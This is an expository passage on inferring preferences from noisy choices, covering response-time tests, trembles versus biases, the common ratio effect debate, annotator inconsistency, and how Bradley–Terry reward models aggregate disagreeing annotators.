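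### Recovering the preference from response times

Without an assumption about the noise, choice frequencies can't show which option has the higher mean utility. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that response times can sometimes fill the gap. Let F_A(t) be the share of A picks that the person makes within time t, and F_B(t) the same for B. A has at least as high a mean utility as B if

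P(A) × F_A(t) ≥ P(B) × F_B(t) for every time t

In terms of counts, the condition is that whatever deadline we set, the person has made at least as many picks of A by then as picks of B. Here are two made-up records with the same 75–25 split. The second belongs to the cyclist who mildly prefers cycling on dry days but strongly prefers the train on wet ones:

| Deadline | First person: picks of A, picks of B | Cyclist: cycling, train |
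|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15, 3 | 0, 25 |
| 2 seconds | 45, 10 | 0, 25 |
| 4 seconds | 75, 25 | 75, 25 |

The first record passes the test at every deadline, so A is better. The cyclist's record fails the test for cycling at one second, because on wet days they choose the train almost at once. It also fails the test for the train at four seconds, so the theorem doesn't establish which is better. Relying on the counts alone would have mistakenly favored cycling.

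The proof assumes that people decide faster when the momentary gap between the options is larger, and that this link is the same whichever option they pick. A pick of A within a given time then means that the gap in favor of A was at least some size s, and a pick of B within the same time means that the gap in favor of B was at least s. So if the condition holds at every deadline, large gaps in favor of A are at least as common as equally large gaps in favor of B, whatever size we look at. The mean gap is

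∫ [P(gap ≥ s) − P(gap ≤ −s)] ds

over all positive s. Since the bracket is never negative, neither is the mean.

The theorem can be applied without knowing the shape of the noise or exactly how speed depends on the gap, but it assumes that equally fast choices reflect equally strong preferences. This assumption replaces a judgment about how to weigh a strong wish on a wet day against a mild wish on a dry one.

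Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also show that if the noise is symmetric, or if people follow a drift-diffusion model, the better option always passes the test. An analyst who believes in the Boltzmann rule therefore loses nothing by using the test, at least with enough data. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) reports that the test revealed a preference in slightly more than 60 percent of the inconsistent choices in John Clithero's experiment on snacks. Other researchers have since applied the test to well-known puzzles about lotteries, such as the common ratio effect.

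A second theorem lets the analyst predict choices they have never observed. Suppose a person usually picks snack A over snack Z, and also usually picks B over Z. These choices alone don't rank A and B unless the noise is the same in both pairs. But if the noise is symmetric, the analyst can rank them using response times. They find the time by which half of all the choices between A and Z have ended in a pick of A, then do the same for B and Z. The person values the snack with the earlier time more, because an earlier time means a larger median gap in value over Z, and under symmetric noise the median gap equals the mean.

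Clithero's data allow a test of this method. His 31 participants compared each of 17 snacks with a reference snack, and also chose between other pairs of the snacks. From the comparisons with the reference snack, the response-time method correctly predicted about 80 percent of the other choices, while a conventional logit model predicted about 74 percent. Many of these predictions didn't need response times, since a person who prefers A to the reference snack and the reference snack to B should prefer A to B. Where this reasoning gave no answer, predictions from response times were right about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

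The method also assumes that speed depends on the gap in the same way for every pair. Benkert and colleagues relax this by making a prediction only if the two times are far enough apart. Accuracy rose as they required a larger difference, eventually approaching 100 percent. They take this as a sign that the link between gap and speed varies across pairs. Accuracy could also have risen because snacks with very different times differ more in value, which makes the choice between them easier to predict.

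With lotteries, the improvement was larger. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023), in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, used two existing experiments in which people had faced each pair of lotteries many times:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 30 |
| Repetitions of each pair | 12 in each of 4 conditions | 20 |
| Correct predictions with response times | 76% | 72% |
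| Correct predictions by the best standard model | 60% | 59% |

Unlike the response-time method, the standard models assumed a particular formula for how people value money, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the response times themselves. The method also lost its advantage when the researchers predicted how often people would choose each lottery, which requires assuming that the noise has the same shape for every pair. In each experiment, at least one standard model did better, although none did better in both.

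Response times can also help when the way a question is presented pushes people towards an answer. Benkert and colleagues consider two versions of a yes-or-no question, one with "yes" already selected and one with "no". They assume that indifferent people accept the selected answer equally fast in both versions. To estimate the true share of "yes", they find the time by which the share who have said "yes" in the first version and the share who have said "no" in the second add up to 100 percent. They tested this on a survey of about 600 people about Covid vaccination, in which a third group saw a neutral version. Their estimate was closer to the neutral group's answers than the average of the two versions was. An assistant that preselects an option for its user creates the same kind of bias, and could correct for it in the same way if it varied which option it preselected.

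### Response times in reward learning

Response times are most useful to a reward model when people nearly always make the same choice when asked again. In a drift-diffusion model with b = 1, a person picks A 98.2 percent of the time if v is 2 and 99.97 percent of the time if v is 4. A learner would need well over a hundred answers to tell these two values of v apart from choices alone. But the mean response time falls from 0.48 to 0.25, a difference that about twenty timed answers would reveal.

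Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, build a training method on this. If Y is +1 for a pick of A and −1 for a pick of B, the two drift-diffusion formulas give

v / b = mean of Y / mean time

In the running case with b = 1, this is 0.50 / 0.91 = 0.55. Annotators usually see each pair only once, so the learner has to estimate the mean time for each pair from its features, and any error in that estimate carries over to the reward. To limit the damage, the method starts with a rough estimate r̃ of the reward gap, for example from the choices alone, and a rough estimate t of the mean time. It then looks for the reward gap r that minimizes the average of

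[Y − (T − t) × r̃ − r × t]²

where T is the actual response time. The middle term corrects for errors in t. If both rough estimates are 10 percent too high, the final estimate is only about 0.9 percent too high. Without the middle term, it would be 9 percent too low.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that when rewards are a weighted sum of features, the error from learning with choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially when the learner also uses response times. Learning with response times beat ordinary preference learning on artificial data and on about 500,000 image comparisons. For the image comparisons, however, they simulated both the choices and the response times, using the drift-diffusion model and the scores of an existing reward model. That test therefore shows how much a learner could gain if people behaved exactly as the drift-diffusion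 model assumes.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, assume much less about how people decide. Some annotators are simply faster than others, so the method compares response times only within a group of similar answers, such as those from one annotator. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to reproduce the ranking, with larger reward gaps for faster answers. An imaginary comparison with a gap of zero goes at the bottom, which pushes the reward model to score the chosen option above the rejected one. For two comparisons with gaps s₁ and s₂, the first faster than the second, the model assigns this ranking the probability

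exp(s₁) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1] × exp(s₂) / [exp(s₂) + 1]

If a group contains a single comparison, only the second factor remains, which is the Bradley–Terry rule. The method can therefore combine timed and untimed answers.

On artificial data, the method predicted choices as well as Bradley–Terry while using 61 to 83 percent of the comparisons. The advantage held when a drift-diffusion model generated the data, although the method doesn't assume one. Kaufmann and colleagues also simulated these response times. Their test on language data used no response times and instead measured the strength of each preference by how much annotators agreed. Both training methods assume that everyone shares one reward function, whereas Federico Echenique and colleagues use response times with answers pooled from people who want different things.

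### When slow answers mislead

The real response times in these studies come from lines, snacks, lotteries and a short survey question, none of which takes long to read. An annotator who compares two long responses from a language model may spend most of the time reading. Sawarni and colleagues treat this extra time as known and subtract it, but they note that in language tasks it can depend on the text. In the running case with b = 1, failing to subtract one unit of reading time would lower the estimated strength of preference from 0.55 to 0.50 / 1.91 = 0.26. A reward model would then learn that people hardly care which of two long responses they get, because the responses take long to read.

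Distractions do less harm if they occur at random. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that their test still favors the better option when response times contain extra noise, provided that the noise in utility is symmetric and the extra noise in response times is unrelated to utility. But an annotator whose attention wanders more during dull comparisons will seem to have weaker preferences about dull subjects.

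Changes in caution are harder to correct for because they can look like changes in preference. In the two-line experiment, people became faster and slightly less accurate as the trials went on. A learner that took speed as a sign of strong preference would conclude that the later pairs mattered more to them. People also took longer when every difference in length was worth twice as much money, which the learner would take as a sign of weaker preference. An assistant that makes the same assumption will conclude that someone cares less about their choice of surgeon than their choice of sandwich if they spend a week on the first and a minute on the second.

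## Telling mistakes from preferences

Suppose the person in the running case strictly prefers A, but on half of all occasions isn't paying attention and picks at random. They take A on all of the attentive occasions and on half of the others, which makes 50 + 25 = 75 percent. This share is the same whether A is slightly better or vastly better. Economists call such a random pick a tremble. If the person trembles with probability ε, then

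P(A) = 1 − ε/2

and the size of the gap doesn't appear in the formula. The Boltzmann estimate of 1.10 then measures only how often the person's attention lapses.

A tremble has nothing to do with the options, while confusion causes more errors the closer the options are in value. A systematic bias pushes the person's judgment in the same direction every time, as when someone falsely believes that B is worth 2 units more than it is. The three lead to different shares of A:

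| True advantage of A | Tremble on half of occasions | Confusion (Boltzmann rule, β = 1) | Confusion plus a bias of 2 units towards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 52% | 13% |
| 1.10 | 75% | 75% | 29% |
| 3 | 75% | 95% | 73% |

If a person's mistakes come only from trembles or confusion, they still pick the better option more than half the time, so an assistant with enough data will learn which option is better. But if the person has a bias, more data can make the assistant more confident in the wrong answer.

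Researchers can tell trembles from confusion by comparing choices across several pairs of options, but not from a single pair. In the line experiment, people made far more errors on difficult pairs than on easy ones, whereas trembles alone would give the same error rate on both. Choices on the easiest pairs also limit how common trembles can be. When students faced each pair of lotteries four times, their choices on the easy pairs varied in only 1.5 percent of cases. If all the students trembled equally often, they picked at random at most about once in 130 choices.

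Even rare trembles distort the Boltzmann estimate when one option is much better. If a person picks at random 2 percent of the time, they choose A at most 99 percent of the time, so the estimate can't exceed 4.60. An assistant would conclude that avoiding a disaster matters no more to the person than some other choice they get right 99 percent of the time.

### What makes a choice a mistake

In the line experiment, the payment rule showed which answers were mistakes, but few choices come with such a rule. The statistician Leonard Savage wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error" when he reversed one of his own preferences, although he accepted that in an important sense preferences can't be wrong. Building on this idea, *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) defines a choice that violates a rule as a mistake if the person would not stand by it after understanding both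 the rule and what their choices imply.

Mistakes can be defined in other ways, and the definitions can conflict. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of finding choices that a person could improve: looking for specific misconceptions, asking how confident the person is, and checking whether the same pattern appears in a related task where it is objectively costly. In the paper's experiments on risky choices, the three methods picked out different choices.

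To apply their definition, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed 110 people, mostly students, 18 rules for choosing between lotteries. Six were standard axioms of decision theory, six were the same axioms reversed, and six were meaningless fillers. For each rule, people decided whether to let it make a later choice for them or choose for themselves. Colored circles stood for the lotteries, so people had to judge each rule in general.

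They then chose from 33 sets of lotteries, many of which had led to violations in earlier experiments. Whenever someone's choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, the screen showed the choices and the rule side by side. The person could change the lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict alone. Any of these decisions could determine their payment.

| Rule | What it requires | People who selected it | Violations corrected to fit the rule | Violations corrected to fit the reversed rule |
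|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 83% | 78% of 63 | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 83% | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 |
| Consistency | If you pick A over B once, always do so | 85% | 79% of 52 | 43% of 7 |
| Stochastic dominance | Pick the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 90% | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 |
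| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third lottery doesn't change your choice | 83% | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 |
| Branch independence | If two lotteries share a part, replacing that part in both doesn't change your choice | 82% | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 |

The first rule in the table has the same name as Luce's condition, but it applies to single choices rather than ratios of probabilities. A person who finds A, B and C equally good and follows the Boltzmann rule satisfies Luce's condition. But after picking A from all three, when offered only A and B, they will pick B half the time, which violates the first rule.

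On average, people selected the standard axioms about 85 percent of the time and the reversed ones about 10 percent. But selecting an axiom didn't make them better at following it. They violated the axioms they had selected 30 percent of the time and those they had declined 24 percent of the time. When they saw that their lottery choices conflicted with an axiom they had selected, they changed the choices in 47 percent of cases, dropped the axiom in 13 percent, and left the conflict alone in 37 percent, perhaps partly because they were tired. In a version of the experiment where declining an axiom cost $1, people left 33 percent of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 65 percent at the last.

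The consistency rule is the most relevant to an assistant, because anyone who picks A 75 times and B 25 times violates it. Most people in this experiment wanted to follow the rule, and they usually corrected their choices when they saw they had broken it. This suggests they would want the assistant to supply A every time. But someone who is indifferent loses nothing by accepting the rule, and Nielsen and Rehbeck note that their design can't identify indifference or a wish to randomize.

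### Which violations people correct

People sometimes changed their choices to fit even the reversed rules, so a correction doesn't prove that the person saw a mistake. They may have just followed the rule on the screen. A better test is whether people change their choices more often to fit an axiom than to fit its reverse.

The independence axiom failed this test when Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the experiment online, in a shorter form, with 500 people. Participants changed their lottery choices in 31 percent of conflicts with the axiom and in 31 percent of conflicts with its reverse. Those with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit the axiom about twice as often as they dropped it, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. If people corrected their choices because they understood the axiom better, we might expect the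 higher scorers to be the ones who favored it.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, applied the test to each axiom in the original data from 110 people. They accounted for correlation among each person's answers and kept people with many violations from counting more than others. People corrected significantly more violations of the axiom than of its reverse for only two axioms, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. For the other four, Bayle and colleagues found no good evidence that people regarded violations as mistakes.

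That isn't evidence that people stood by those violations, especially for consistency. Few people selected the reversed consistency rule, which left only seven violations to compare with, so even a large difference could have been due to chance. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that people often fail to recognize violations of the more complicated axioms, which would mean that some mistakes remain even after someone points them out.

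They then ran an experiment with 451 people online, testing only independence of irrelevant alternatives. The original pattern held, but the differences were smaller. People selected the axiom 78 percent of the time and its reverse 51 percent of the time. On average, those who had violated the rule they selected corrected 21 percent of the violations if it was the axiom and 7 percent if it was the reverse. Under the reversed rule, someone who had just picked A over B and C would get B when only A and B were left. It is hard to see why half of the participants would want this, so many of them probably misread the rule or weren't paying attention. People also left most violations of the axiom uncorrected, even though it was one of the two best supported.

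Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached a different conclusion after changing the design. They suspected that the reversed rules had made the standard axioms look better, so they left those rules out. They also showed participants how the outcomes of the two lotteries were linked, which can give people a reason to break an axiom. In one pair, both lotteries had a 20 percent chance of €30, but the first had a 42 percent chance of €9 and the second only 38 percent, so the first was better by stochastic dominance. But one random number determined both outcomes, and for a fifth of the possible numbers the first lottery paid nothing while the second paid €30. Someone who would strongly regret that outcome might choose the second on purpose.

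In this experiment, 237 people considered four axioms and selected them between 40 and 83 percent of the time. Everyone, including people who had never selected the axiom, could revise all their decisions. Of the violations the researchers could clearly classify, 70 percent were intentional and 30 percent were mistakes. Violations of transitivity were also mostly intentional, which conflicts with the reanalysis by Bayle and colleagues.

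The classification partly explains the difference. Herweg and colleagues call a violation intentional if the person rejects the axiom in the end and still violates it. This includes anyone who declined the axiom at the start and then clicked through the revision screens without changing anything, whether they were standing by their choices or had stopped paying attention. A person counted as having made a mistake only if they changed something. In the original experiment, by contrast, only people who had selected an axiom could revise violations of it, so the count excluded those who had rejected it from the start.

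In the running case, an assistant could similarly show the person their record and offer to supply A from now on. Someone whose attention had lapsed would have good reason to accept, while the cyclist, who takes the train on wet days, would refuse. But someone who picked A because of a false belief about what it contains would accept too, so the assistant would also have to check what the person believes about A.

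### How noise can imitate a preference

An analyst can also mistake noise for a preference if the noise affects some questions more than others. The best-studied example is the common ratio effect, which violates the independence axiom. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a well-known version in 1979:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First question | A: $3,000 for certain | B: 80% chance of $4,000 |
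| Second question | C: 25% chance of $3,000 | D: 20% chance of $4,000 |

Eighty percent of their participants chose A over B, but 65 percent chose D over C. The second question is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. Under expected utility, if we set the utility of winning nothing to zero, then

U(C) − U(D) = ¼ × [U(A) − U(B)]

so anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D.

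Now suppose a person follows expected utility but chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. If A is better than B by 1 unit, they pick A 73 percent of the time. C is better than D by only 0.25 units, so they pick C 56 percent of the time. The person seems to become more willing to take risks, although their preferences haven't changed.

For one person, this kind of noise can reduce the share of C towards 50 percent but never below it. In a group, the share can fall below 50 percent. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A to B by 2 units and the other 40 percent prefer B to A by 8 units. The group picks A 53 percent of the time. Between C and D, the gaps shrink to 0.5 and 2 units. The people who prefer C then choose much more randomly, while those who prefer D still usually pick it, so C's share is 42 percent. The group mostly picks A over B and D over C, although no individual's preference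 has changed.

Kahneman and Tversky's result is too extreme for this explanation. Under the Boltzmann rule, someone whose utility gap is divided by four will still pick C at least 0.70 times as often as they picked A, however large the gap was. If a group picks A 80 percent of the time, it must pick C at least 56 percent of the time, even if people differ in their values and β's. Kahneman and Tversky's participants picked C only 35 percent of the time. If people were also much noisier about the second question, the minimum would fall to 40 percent, and sampling error might account for the remaining 5 points.

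### The dispute over the common ratio effect

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people for amounts of money (*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, 2024). For the first question, people stated the sure amount that would be as good as B. For the second, they stated the prize that would make a 25 percent chance of winning it as good as D. Under expected utility, the two amounts should be equal, but someone who especially likes certainty will state a lower amount for the first. If errors in the stated amounts average zero, they don't affect the average difference between the two.

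The experiment found no systematic preference of this kind among 900 people online. The same people also made ordinary choices, and their answers showed how noise could produce the common ratio effect in people without such a preference.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object that errors in utility may not average out in dollars. Suppose a person values money at its square root. An 80 percent chance of $25 has a utility of 0.8 × 5 = 4, so it is worth $16 for certain. If the person misjudges the utility by half a unit, up or down equally often, they will state $12.25 or $20.25, which average $16.25. In the second task, the person states the prize that would make a 25 percent chance of winning it as good as a 20 percent chance of $25. The utility is now 1, and the correct prize is again $16. But an error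 of half a unit is larger relative to a utility of 1, and the person will state $4 or $36, which average $20. An analyst who compared the averages would infer a common ratio preference that the person doesn't have.

In this example the bias makes the effect look stronger, so it can't explain why the 900 people showed no effect. But if people make larger errors in the first task, the bias can make the effect look weaker. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, with suitable risk aversion and errors, an expected utility maximizer could produce any pair of positive average valuations. Instead of comparing averages, an analyst can count how often one stated amount exceeds the other, but that requires assumptions about how the errors in the two tasks are related.

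They also question whether the noise belongs where the Boltzmann rule puts it. If the person's utility for money varies from one occasion to the next, then at each moment the person ranks C and D the same way as A and B. In that case, dividing the probabilities by four would leave the share at 73 percent, and a fall to 56 percent would be real evidence against expected utility.

Since the right model of noise is uncertain, they recommend counting a common ratio effect only if at least half of the choices favor A and at least half favor D, with a strict majority for one of them. By this standard, the effect appears in 41 percent and its reverse in 7 percent of the 143 earlier experimental designs that Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann collected from 39 articles for *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2022). In the data from the 900 people, each appears in 10 percent of cases.

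The 50 percent standard works for one person's repeated choices under many models of noise, but the mixed group above shows that it can fail for pooled data. Echenique and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that pooled choices are informative only if people share some preferences. A stricter test could allow for any mixture of people who each pick their preferred option at least half the time, but it would almost never detect the effect. In 10,000 simulations of people whose preferences really did reverse, the stricter test rejected expected utility 3 times, while the 50 percent standard rejected it 9,727 times.

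Repeated choices by the same person avoid the problem of pooling. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, had 115 students choose between each pair of lotteries 11 times. They then applied the test that uses response times to find which option has the higher mean utility. In one set, the choice was between 16 Swiss francs for certain and an 80 percent chance of 21 francs, followed by a version with both probabilities divided by four. The test revealed a preference in about 89 percent of cases. These are the results for students whose preferences it revealed in both versions:

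| Set of lotteries | Preferred the risky option to the certain one | Preferred the risky option after scaling down | Minimum share whose preference reversed as the effect predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 9% | 61% | 52% |
| II | 12% | 65% | 54% |
| III | 14% | 52% | 37% |

The last column is the difference between the other two, calculated before rounding. At least that many students preferred the risky option only after scaling, which means they reversed their preference.

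This is strong evidence that noise isn't the whole explanation, but the test relies on the assumption that equally fast choices reflect equally strong preferences. A sure 16 francs is easier to evaluate than a gamble, and if people pick it faster for that reason alone, the test could wrongly favor it. The test also can't distinguish a preference from a bias. If someone always treats chances of 20 and 25 percent as nearly equal because they can't feel the difference, their reversal will look like a real preference.

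McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, who ran the valuation experiment, have since found a common ratio preference. For *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), they collected valuations from 2,102 people for 20 combinations of probabilities. The preference was modest on average. It was stronger when the second question's probabilities were smaller relative to the first's, and it disappeared when the two were most similar. Choices showed the same average pattern as valuations. A third of the 143 earlier designs used Kahneman and Tversky's own probabilities, which produce a larger effect than others do, so the older literature made the effect look more general than it is.

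The two sides now agree that some people's preferences reverse. They still disagree about how to test for the effect when choices are noisy, and it is unclear how common the effect is outside the usual questions. The valuations and response times also don't show whether people would want to correct the reversal. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, people corrected about a third of their violations of independence, which was not reliably more than the share they corrected for the reversed rule. Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse gave people arguments against their choices in similar problems, and Herweg and colleagues report that many kept those choices. If a user takes the sure $3,000 but also prefers the 20 percent chance of $4,000, an assistant shouldn't assume that either choice is a mistake.

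## Inconsistent annotators and disagreeing annotators

Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two AI responses once each, and 75 of them pick A. A Bradley–Terry fit turns these labels into the usual gap of 1.10, but very different groups of people could have produced them:

| Group | Share of A | People who give the same answer when asked again | Pairs of different people who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
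| Everyone picks A with a probability of 75 percent | 75% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 75 people always pick A and 25 always pick B | 75% | 100% | 62.5% |
| 50 people always pick A and 50 answer at random | 75% | 75% | 62.5% |

The last column never changes, because the chance that two people agree depends only on the overall share: 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. So agreement between annotators can't show whether they disagree with one another or with themselves. For that, developers have to ask the same people again. If p is the probability that a particular annotator picks A, then

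agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 × variance of p across annotators

The difference is zero if everyone leans towards A equally, and it grows as people's settled views diverge. The formula assumes that people answer afresh the second time. If they remember their first answer and repeat it, they will look more settled than they are.

Most measurements of annotators are of the less informative kind, which compares different people. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, list agreement rates from earlier work of 73 to 77 percent for text summaries and 63 percent for helpfulness and harmlessness. In their own experiment, about nine people rated each of 200 written AI responses from 1 to 100. Differences between the responses accounted for only 24 percent of the variation in single ratings. Averages over nine people were much more reliable, at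 0.74 out of 1. But each person rated a response only once, so the experiment can't separate lasting differences between people from passing ones in the other 76 percent. A reliable average also doesn't show that any one person's opinion is stable.

### Answers without a settled preference

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question again months later. He concluded that they had no opinion and had answered anyway. Such an answer is called a non-attitude. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) add that answers shift dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know", and that non-attitudes don't predict what people do.

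A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. Paul Slovic set out this view in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). For example, people choose one gamble over another but then put a higher price on the one they turned down, and they react differently to a 90 percent survival rate and a 10 percent mortality rate. Unlike a non-attitude, which carries no information about values, a constructed preference shows what the person favors when they have a certain consideration in mind.

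Labels that reflect non-attitudes don't have to split evenly. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, people gave slightly higher ratings to the response they saw second. If annotators with no opinion have a habit like this and always see the responses in the same order, their labels will look like a real preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both kinds of answer in two public datasets. In PRISM, 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and rated the responses from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Neither dataset includes a planned retest, so the researchers searched for similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent).

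These shares probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, so in the others the person may have had a good reason to rate them differently. A wider pool of PRISM pairs gave a share of about 55 percent, which shows how much the result depends on what counts as a repeat. In PluriHarms, no two prompts were identical. In one pair, the first prompt asked how a school records grades and the second asked what personal details it keeps on its pupils. About half of the annotators rated the second more than 15 points higher. That difference counts towards the 35.7 percent, although Ghafouri and colleagues consider it sensible. When they took the meaning of the prompts into account, they found strong inconsistency in 78 of the 673 pairs, or 11.6 percent.

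The best evidence in PluriHarms comes from three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. Ratings of the two wordings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One pair asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The average harm rating was 80 for one wording and 65 for the other, and one annotator rated them 100 and 0.

For PRISM, the researchers took the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical, and judged what lay behind each:

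| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A response that agreed with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

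The researchers selected all 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the table doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among annotators' answers. They also inferred people's states of mind from the content. They classified all 18 cases with greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain such different ratings. But there might be one, because PRISM shows people several models' responses to their opening message, and a plain greeting may look better or worse depending on the responses next to it.

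### Does inconsistency change the labels?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent annotators' errors lean in one direction, so developers can't average them out by collecting more labels, as they could if the errors were random around the same average as everyone else's ratings. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. Annotators who were more consistent by this measure rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average.

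This measure has a serious weakness, because prompts on the same theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are. Someone who gives 10 to a question about preventing self-harm and 90 to a question about methods of self-harm is making a reasonable distinction, but the gap counts as inconsistency. The 13-point difference may therefore reflect that some people judge by topic and others judge each request, without either group being confused.

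The researchers also simulated majority votes by five annotators on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority for 18.6 percent of prompts. In their detailed results, 17 prompts flip when only the more consistent half of annotators vote, and 11 flip when only the less consistent half do. If the percentage refers to the dataset's 150 prompts, it matches the sum of the two counts, and filtering out the less consistent half alone would flip about 11 percent. A flipped label isn't necessarily a better one, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

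*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a proper retest of choices between AI responses. In this study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them and the other didn't. Ten of the participants came back after three days and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices:

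| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Disagreement between people can't explain any of this inconsistency, because everyone judged answers to their own questions. If each person had the same probability of picking their favored response every time, and every mismatch was a reversal, 68 percent agreement would imply that this probability was 80 percent. Some mismatches may be milder, because people could also answer "about the same".

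The sample is small, with only ten people and 75 comparisons. Even if we treat the comparisons as independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 78 percent, and the difference between "slightly" and "much" could be due to chance. The researchers also picked the pairs whose answers differed most, so annotators may be less consistent on ordinary pairs.

People may be more consistent when they describe responses than when they say which they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated 24 of the pairs again with the order reversed. They gave the same rating for 16 of the 24 pairs on overall similarity, 18 on form and 19 on meaning, and ratings changed by at most a third of a point on average. But this retest was even smaller, and the two tasks differ in too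 many ways for a direct comparison.

### Can a better noise model solve the problem?

Machine learning already has tools for unreliable labels, such as a separate β for each annotator or a noise term for each question. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models could fit the data, but argue that different kinds of answer need different treatment. They say developers should discard or downweight non-attitudes, ask more carefully where people construct their preferences, and repair the task where people misunderstand it. Only settled preferences are ready to use as they are. The researchers accept that if an annotator picks A in 75 percent of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference. But they worry that a single noise distribution doesn't distinguish answers that carry no information about values from answers whose information depends on the wording.

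A noise model can represent a non-attitude by setting β to zero for that person and question, but it can't find non-attitudes in single labels. In the table at the start of this section, a common gap of 1.10 perfectly fits the labels from 50 people who answer at random and 50 who always pick A. So for non-attitudes, the dispute is more about what data to collect than about which formula to use. Ghafouri and colleagues have a stronger case on the effect of wording. If one wording makes a prompt seem 15 points more harmful than another, no estimate of noise can show which wording gives the right answer.

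Repeating questions is fairly cheap. On a task that costs $5,000, repeating 5 percent of the items would add $250. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5 to 8 percent of an annotator's items be repeats, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That many repeats would identify people who answer almost at random, but not much more. If someone agrees with themselves on 68 percent of 20 repeats, their true rate could be anywhere from about 45 to 85 percent.

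Repeating a question also won't reveal that annotators understand it differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently, so they will seem to have different values when they are answering different questions. A developer who trains a separate model for each of them has misread the problem, since clearer instructions might have removed the disagreement.

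### What one reward model does with disagreement

Now suppose annotators understand the question and hold firm but different views. A developer who fits one set of Bradley–Terry scores to all their labels combines those views. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this fit ranks responses by their average win rate, meaning how often each one beats the others. This is equivalent to a voting method called the Borda rule.

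The proof is short. Write s(y) for the score of response y. At the best fit, the predicted win rate of every response matches its actual one:

average over z of P(y beats z) = average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−[s(y) − s(z)]))

where z runs over all the responses. The right-hand side increases with s(y), so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation back to Zermelo. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score.

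Average win rate can differ from average value. Suppose 60 percent of people value responses A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, while the other 40 percent value them at 0.2, 1 and 0. Everyone always picks the response they value more:

| Response | Wins against the other two | Average win rate | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 100% against C | 80% | 0.68 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 0.94 |
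| C | None | 0% | 0 |

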